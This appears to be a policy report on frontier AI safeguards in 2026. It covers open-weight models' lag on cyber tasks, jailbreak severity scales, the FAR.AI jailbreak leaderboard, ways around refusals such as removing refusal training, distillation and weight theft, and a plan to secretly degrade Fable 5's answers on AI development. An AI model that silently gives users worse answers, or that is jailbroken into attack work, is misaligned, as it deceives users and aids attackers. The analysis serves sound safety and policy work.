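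Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on that list because no provider can restrict or monitor a copy on an attacker's own server. An attacker could have used it instead of Fable 5 and got the same results, so on this evidence the technique in Amazon's report gave attackers no uplift.

However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, while its two newest models were offline and it needed to persuade officials that the fault was minor. It did not say how many attempts each model had or whether its testers told the models where in the code to look, which would have made the flaws easier to find.

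The comparison also concerns only one report, in which Fable 5 did routine defensive work, so it is weak evidence of what someone could do with full use of the same weights. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and government tests in July support the more general claim that the best closed models were well ahead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3, then Moonshot AI's newest model, with the strongest US models, which had their safeguards switched off. On average, the US models reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

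In the summer of 2026, attackers therefore had an equally good alternative for finding simple flaws, but they could not download anything comparable for turning difficult flaws into complete attacks. Fable 5's classifiers blocked both kinds of work, so their critics and defenders both had real evidence.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models keep improving, so an attacker who has no alternative to a closed model today may have one in a few months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

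AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that require ten years' experience in security. It then found the closed models with the most similar scores and counted the months between releases. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

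The lag was longer in tests of whole attacks. AISI runs these on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model for hacking even at release. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline range.

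AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long job, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. However, AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Either way, the lag had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI's internal tests found for most of 2025.

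The research group Epoch AI measured general ability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months.

Epoch's test for catching up is lenient. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and an open-weight model passes if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

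Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which is another reason to think four months is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them for the public tests. Companies also sometimes hold back their best closed models, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos model, so an index of released models can understate the gap.

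An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on another general index in June. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 scored 60. Closed models had just made a large jump, so the nine-point gap is a better measure of what Fable 5's safeguards were withholding than the 3.4-month lag.

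### What the lag implied for Fable 5

If the cybersecurity lag stays between four and seven months, it gives rough dates for when an open-weight model should match each closed one:

| Closed model | Match after four months | Match after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos model, April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

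The April date matters for Fable 5 because the first Mythos model already had much the same hacking abilities then. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made that April. Later releases provide partial evidence on whether they have.

Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, scoring 32% on ExploitBench compared with 24%. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

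Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index and matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That means January or February 2026 if counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement, or March or April if counted back from Epoch's publication in October. Even by the later dates, GLM-5.3 had at best just reached the level of the first Mythos model.

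Open-weight models came closer in ordinary programming. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

The four-month forecast for the Mythos models' hacking abilities was therefore probably too short. The seven-month forecast still fits the evidence, although a match in November would be too recent to show up in any of these tests. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers seem to have withheld hacking abilities that attackers could not get from a downloadable model for at least four months after launch.

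Attackers may have caught up sooner on particular tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is. But Fable 5.1, the newest Fable model at the time, still blocked exploit development in general, including work like this that an open-weight model could do.

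The best closed models had also improved. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but was concerned that the vulnerabilities might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from more recent vulnerabilities, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In December, AISI announced that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test was easier for the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave them a better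 starting position than AISI intended.

Even so, if GPT-5.6 Sol could not do it, the open-weight models of the time probably couldn't either. Astra's safeguards were blocking access to an ability that attackers could not get from a downloaded model, and by AISI's estimate of the lag, they would not be able to until sometime between January and April 2027. The safeguards on any one model gradually lose their value, but providers keep releasing stronger models that need them.

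### Biology

The cybersecurity lag is not evidence about biology, and AISI warns against using its results to judge other abilities. A model can be good at breaking into networks but poor at laboratory work, or the reverse.

Anthropic claims that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, a robust safeguard could prevent a great deal of harm. The claim comes from Anthropic's own assessments, and to judge it, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic compared the model with. A fair comparison would include the best open-weight models, published research and the help of a trained scientist. Blocked biology questions go to Opus 5, so the classifiers withhold only the help that Fable 5 can give and Opus 5 cannot.

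That advantage may not last. AISI found that models released by October 2025 outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. It also cited outside data suggesting that open-weight models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months. If the same lag applied in biology, open-weight models would have reached that level in the first half of 2026. This is a guess, since the lag in biology may differ and Fable 5 is well beyond the models AISI tested.

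The safeguards on open-weight models would not make up for this. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US comparison models, and that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Knowledge is also only part of what an attacker needs. Someone who lacks materials, equipment or practical skill may fail with any model, in which case the uplift is small even if the model's answers are unique. Someone who has all of those but lacks one piece of expertise could gain a lot. Safeguards make such a person less likely to succeed for as long as no alternative model is available.

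### Other ways around a safeguard

A closed model's safeguards offer limited protection if another company sells a comparable model with weaker ones, because attackers can switch to it without waiting for open-weight models to catch up. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, while Moonshot could still block requests on its own servers. The safeguards did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits or attack networks. For tasks that Kimi K3 could do, a stricter classifier at Anthropic would mostly have sent attackers to Moonshot.

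*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that attackers can sometimes do harmful work by dividing it among several models, even if each one is safe by itself.

Refusal training is weak protection in an open-weight model, because users can often train it away. AISI did not need to do that in its tests, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused, and repeating a refused task a few times was enough to get them to comply. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within about ten days of GLM-5.2's release, people in Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that advantage disappears once someone removes the refusal training.

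Z.ai tried to limit the risk from GLM-5.3 by having vetted security partners evaluate it before release. This gave defenders a two-week head start, which is short but better than none. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 320 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary laptop has far less than that, but a criminal group could rent a suitable server.

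Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Any strong model a provider sells could therefore help competitors catch up, which is one reason Fable 5 has a classifier against distillation. Safeguards against misuse may also limit what developers can copy, because they can train only on the answers they get. For example, a classifier that blocks exploit development keeps answers containing exploits out of the training data.

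This might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at developing exploits. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for the gap, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* favors a simpler explanation for Z.ai's rapid progress, that the company is very good at building models and has done so for longer than almost anyone. KrASIA quotes Z.ai as calling GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities "emergent", which suggests that they came partly from better coding in general. If so, a distilled model could learn much of what it needs for hacking from harmless programming answers, and blocking security answers would slow it only a little.

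Stealing Fable 5's weights would give an attacker the Mythos model with no classifiers and no logs. But the thief would have to break into one of the most closely guarded companies in the industry and then find the hardware to run a very large model, so theft is more realistic for a government than for an ordinary criminal. Good classifiers make theft more attractive to a government because they block the easier option of misusing the model through the provider's own service.

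### What defenders gained from the delay

A temporary advantage is useful if defenders fix their software before attackers catch up, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The best evidence that this can work comes from an early collaboration with Mozilla, in which Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148.

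Mozilla then got access to the first Mythos model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. The new model did not find all of these bugs, but attackers who later got an equally good model would find far fewer flaws in an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

Many other organisations would struggle to do the same. Mozilla controls its own code, and most browsers update themselves, but a hospital may depend on equipment it can't update without taking it out of use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who points out that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

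A delay helps defenders who install fixes quickly more than those who install them slowly. A company that installs half of its outstanding fixes each month will have installed 97% of them after five months, while one that installs a tenth each month will have installed only 41%.

Publishing a fix can also put organisations that are slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can study it to find the original flaw. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, independently built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, each giving an ordinary user full control of the system. Epoch's results with GLM-5.3 show that attackers could do some of this work with an open-weight model by October.

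The blogger jyn thought GLM-5.3 Flash meant that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were running out of time, and that installing fixes was the hard part that remained. Similarly, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also warned that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

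Mozilla's example shows that the delay can be valuable, but we can't judge from one well-run software project how much the delay has helped the world's hospitals, water companies and small businesses.

### Records, ease and scale

Anthropic's logs helped it trace the GTG-1002 campaign, but a very strict classifier may drive attackers to open-weight models on private servers, where nobody can monitor them. If another model can do a task equally well, a provider might protect more people by allowing the request and watching the account than by blocking it. Blocking is the better choice when no other model can do the task, because providers often detect misuse only after the damage is done.

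Two models with similar abilities can still differ in how useful they are to an attacker. A closed model works as soon as someone opens an account, while an open-weight model needs hardware and some technical skill. The best closed models also succeed more often. If Kimi K3 really completes an attack like The Last Ones one time in ten, an attacker who tried it once on each of 1,000 similar networks would break into about 100 of them. With the best closed models, which succeed six or seven times in ten, the attacker would break into 600 or 700.

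But an attacker can try the weaker model repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. This takes up to ten times as much computing and gives defenders more chances to notice, but open-weight models are often cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was also the weakest of these models.

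Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that cheap, private models matter more than the strongest ones. Most criminal groups do not depend on any single difficult task and could benefit from a model that helps with many ordinary ones, such as writing malicious software and managing several break-ins at once. They can already use GLM-5.2 for this, without safeguards or a provider watching. If Saxe is right, most of the harm from AI hacking will come through models that Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers do not cover.

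His argument is convincing for ordinary crime, where most victims have weak defences and a moderately good model is enough. It is less convincing for banks, power grids and other well-defended targets, where the results on ExploitBench and Zero Energy suggest that the extra ability of the best models matters. The safeguards on closed models probably protect these targets much more than they protect the victims of ordinary crime.

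### What would settle the question

An experiment could directly measure uplift over the best alternative. Teams of similar skill would attack the same simulated network, some using an unguarded Mythos or Astra model, some the best open-weight model, and some ordinary tools. The difference between the first two groups would show how much help the safeguards withhold. Including both novices and experts would show who gains the most. The Zero Energy test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

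AISI could also run each new open-weight model on Zero Energy and publish the date when one first succeeds. That date would show how long Astra's advantage on that kind of attack lasted, so nobody would have to infer it from an average lag.

A provider could test a classifier by giving AISI or CAISI a random sample of the tasks it blocks and having the institute measure how many the best open-weight model completes. If the model completed nearly all of them, the provider would have little reason to keep blocking that kind of work. Anthropic's decision in September to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities would be consistent with that result. If the model completed few of them, critics could no longer say that attackers can simply use another model. An institute could also repeat the comparison from the Amazon report, giving each model the same number of attempts and no hints about where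 to look. In biology, the institute would have to keep the tasks secret and use harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones.

Measuring what defenders gained requires four dates for each serious flaw that Glasswing's partners find: when they found it, when a fix came out, when most users had installed the fix, and when an open-weight model could first exploit the flaw. The safeguards protect users if most of them install the fixes before an open-weight model can exploit the flaws, but only postpone the attacks if the fixes usually come later.

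## Who decides what is blocked and how serious a failure is

Comparing a guarded model with its alternatives can show how much harm a block prevents, but someone still has to choose which harms to guard against and how serious a failure must be to take a model offline. Providers make most of these choices themselves, although the US government overruled Anthropic in June 2026 on whether a failure was serious enough.

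### What Fable 5 blocks

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the four categories of security work it had trained its classifiers to recognise:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, defacing websites | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
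| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

These categories depend on whether Anthropic judges that an activity helps attackers more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software. It prohibits them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage. Another provider could reasonably put them in the second category.

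The cybersecurity classifiers also exclude thefts from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics and that it does not consider others harmful. But a scam that empties someone's savings may do more harm than a defaced website, so what counts as "cybersecurity" is also a policy choice.

Fable 5's classifiers against distillation and frontier AI development are harder to justify as protection against attackers. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries, and that someone could release such models without proper safeguards. It restricted AI development for a similar reason, fearing it would speed up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well guarded, although it was unsure how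 severe this risk was.

Both restrictions also protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its biology safeguards narrow, because it may lose a customer when it blocks a biologist. It has much less reason to narrow restrictions that obstruct its rivals.

### The hidden restriction on AI development

At launch, Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. The restriction applied to work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models. To do this, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activations or make small changes to its weights. The launch post described the other new classifiers but not this restriction, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a system card of more than 300 pages.

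In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (about 300 of every million requests), mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The original passage explained why Anthropic wanted to withhold this help but not why it wanted to do so secretly. The likely reason is that a visible block would show a rival which requests to reword, while a rival who received a plausible but mediocre answer might not realise anything was wrong.

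Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic could block cybersecurity and biology requests openly, even if this frustrated users. He objected to the model becoming less intelligent without notice, because he could no longer trust it for his own work. He also warned that a company could later have its model silently manipulate a workplace it considered unsafe, though he did not accuse Anthropic of this.

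Lambert suspected a commercial motive, partly because Anthropic used a classifier and a visible fallback for the other subjects but not for this one. He asked why it would treat this subject differently if the concern was safety.

The secrecy would have caused problems even for people with no interest in competing with Anthropic. An academic testing how well Fable 5 writes training software might have published a score that was too low and never found out. The small share of affected traffic did little to reassure users, because none of them could tell whether they were in it.

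Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate, if partly competitive, reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake.

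Mowshowitz seems right that a company can refuse to help its competitors, but that its customers need to know when they are getting a worse product. The reversal ended the secrecy but not the restriction, so Anthropic still decides which AI research counts as frontier development. Critics knew about the hidden version only because Anthropic had disclosed it. A provider that disclosed nothing might degrade answers for months before anyone could prove it.

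### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the US government had no common scale for judging how serious Amazon's finding was. *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian report in Компьютерное Обозрение based on Politico's coverage, says both sides agreed that the government lacked clear tools for assessing such incidents. They then began working on shared criteria.

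Anthropic was also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The table applies them to the Amazon report, with the third column following Anthropic's account as far as it goes:

| Criterion | What it measures | Likely score for the Amazon report | Why another assessor might disagree |
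|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker models could do the same work | Weaker models may have needed more attempts or more guidance |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | Low, because it unlocked one kind of borderline task | Officials claimed that other companies had reached the model's full cyber abilities |
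| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack | Moderate, because the technique was simple but produced only one exploit | A skilled attacker might quickly exploit the other flaws too |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Low while Amazon kept it confidential | A technique this simple might as well have been public |

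The jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, in the first row. Under the draft, that ends the scoring and gives the jailbreak the lowest of five levels, "informational", however easy it is to find and use. If an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other three scores would count as well. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore change the final rating a lot, especially since Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

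An assessor could reasonably dispute the score of zero. If Kimi K2.7 needed fifty attempts to find what Fable 5 found on its first, the jailbreak would have saved an attacker some time. The assessor might also want to know what the technique could have unlocked if Amazon's researchers had taken it further. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a score when the formula understates the danger, but not lower it.

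CNAS proposed different criteria in June, including how long a jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that gets a single answer is less useful to an attacker than one that lasts through a long autonomous task. To score the technique in the Amazon report this way, testers would have had to try it on whole attacks.

On the public evidence, a score at or near zero still seems right, because an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 instead.

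### A moving baseline

A jailbreak's score can fall over time because the draft compares the jailbreak with the tools available when it is scored. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

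This makes sense as a measure of uplift, but it could let companies use each other's faults to excuse their own. Suppose two companies' models have the same weakness. If each company counts the other's model as an existing tool, both can rate the weakness at zero and neither has to fix it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, found that several measure risk relative to their competitors and warned that this could weaken everyone's standards over time. A safer baseline would include open-weight models and ordinary hacking tools but exclude faults that a competitor could still fix.

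In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that one was based on the other. The Forum uses almost the same four criteria as Anthropic, scores each from zero to three and also allows the baseline to change. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if the model becomes about as capable as it would be without safeguards.

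As of early December, the industry's common framework is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. The draft also covers only cybersecurity, according to Kumari, in *Explained*, so companies still have no shared way to rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* expressed unease about Anthropic helping to write rules for the whole industry. The Forum's version shares that influence among more companies, but all of the Forum's founders sell models that the framework would rate.

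### What governments can require

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5's release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

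Under that framework, the government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or approval.

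The classified test measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a test of the weights alone could not distinguish them. Officials would also have to attack Fable 5's classifiers to judge whether it was safe to sell.

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time. The directive set no standard for safeguards, but Anthropic retrained a classifier while trying to get the controls lifted. US officials could therefore put great pressure on a company whose safeguards worried them, even without a published standard. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as "voluntary in form", but a company deciding whether to cooperate now has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

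CAISI and Britain's AISI also need companies' consent to test models before release, and Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. After the suspension, Anthropic promised US testers more help, including staff to work alongside them, computing power and early copies of its threat reports. Other developers need not match these promises. Anthropic wants the industry to start with a voluntary standard, with regulation to follow.

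The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The research nonprofit METR based its sample company policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), mainly on the code. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the policy, the company sets out how it will decide when a risk is unacceptable, what safeguards it will use and who is accountable.

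A policy like this commits a company to a process for choosing safeguards, but the company still writes the classifier's rules and sets the threshold. METR's list of risks includes cyberattacks and weapons, which Fable 5's classifiers cover, but not building a competing model. Anthropic could argue, though, that faster AI development makes loss of control more likely.

### Company discretion and outside judgement

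Providers know their systems well and can change them quickly, as Anthropic did with its hidden restriction. Detailed rules set by outsiders could become outdated just as quickly. A regulation copied from Fable 5's restrictions in July might still have prohibited the vulnerability searches that Anthropic chose to allow in September.

Companies' own policies do little to limit this discretion. The review of twelve safety policies found that most companies say only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". The policies also did not make clear who inside each company made the final decision. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

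The differences between companies are the best argument for an outside standard. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI used publicly known techniques to test four leading models with 1,500 attacks each. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

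| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The test shows that two large companies had left their models open to attacks their competitors already knew how to stop, though it does not show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can withstand new techniques. For any task Grok 4.5 can do, an attacker could spend $58 on it instead of trying to defeat Fable 5. Requiring all four companies to block known attacks would probably prevent more harm than making Anthropic repair another narrow fault. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard of this kind. A regulator could enforce it without deciding every disputed question about what to block, because anyone with access to a model can check whether a known attack still works.

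When a new jailbreak appears, the provider should probably make the first repair because it can act fastest, and an independent body should decide how serious the failure was. Users would not have to wait for an official decision to get some protection, and the provider would not grade its own failure. A body like CAISI could do the grading if it had the technical staff and published its reasons.

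Outsiders lack most of the information needed for an independent assessment. The public has not seen Amazon's full report, the other five companies' findings or the miss rate of Anthropic's updated biology classifier. The government's test of cyber abilities is classified, so outsiders can't check where officials set the threshold. Even in December 2026, most public data on model safety came from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

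Researchers who find jailbreaks could supply some of what is missing, but AI Frontiers reports that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report faults. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, share it with other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers recommends that Anthropic offer the same terms for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons.
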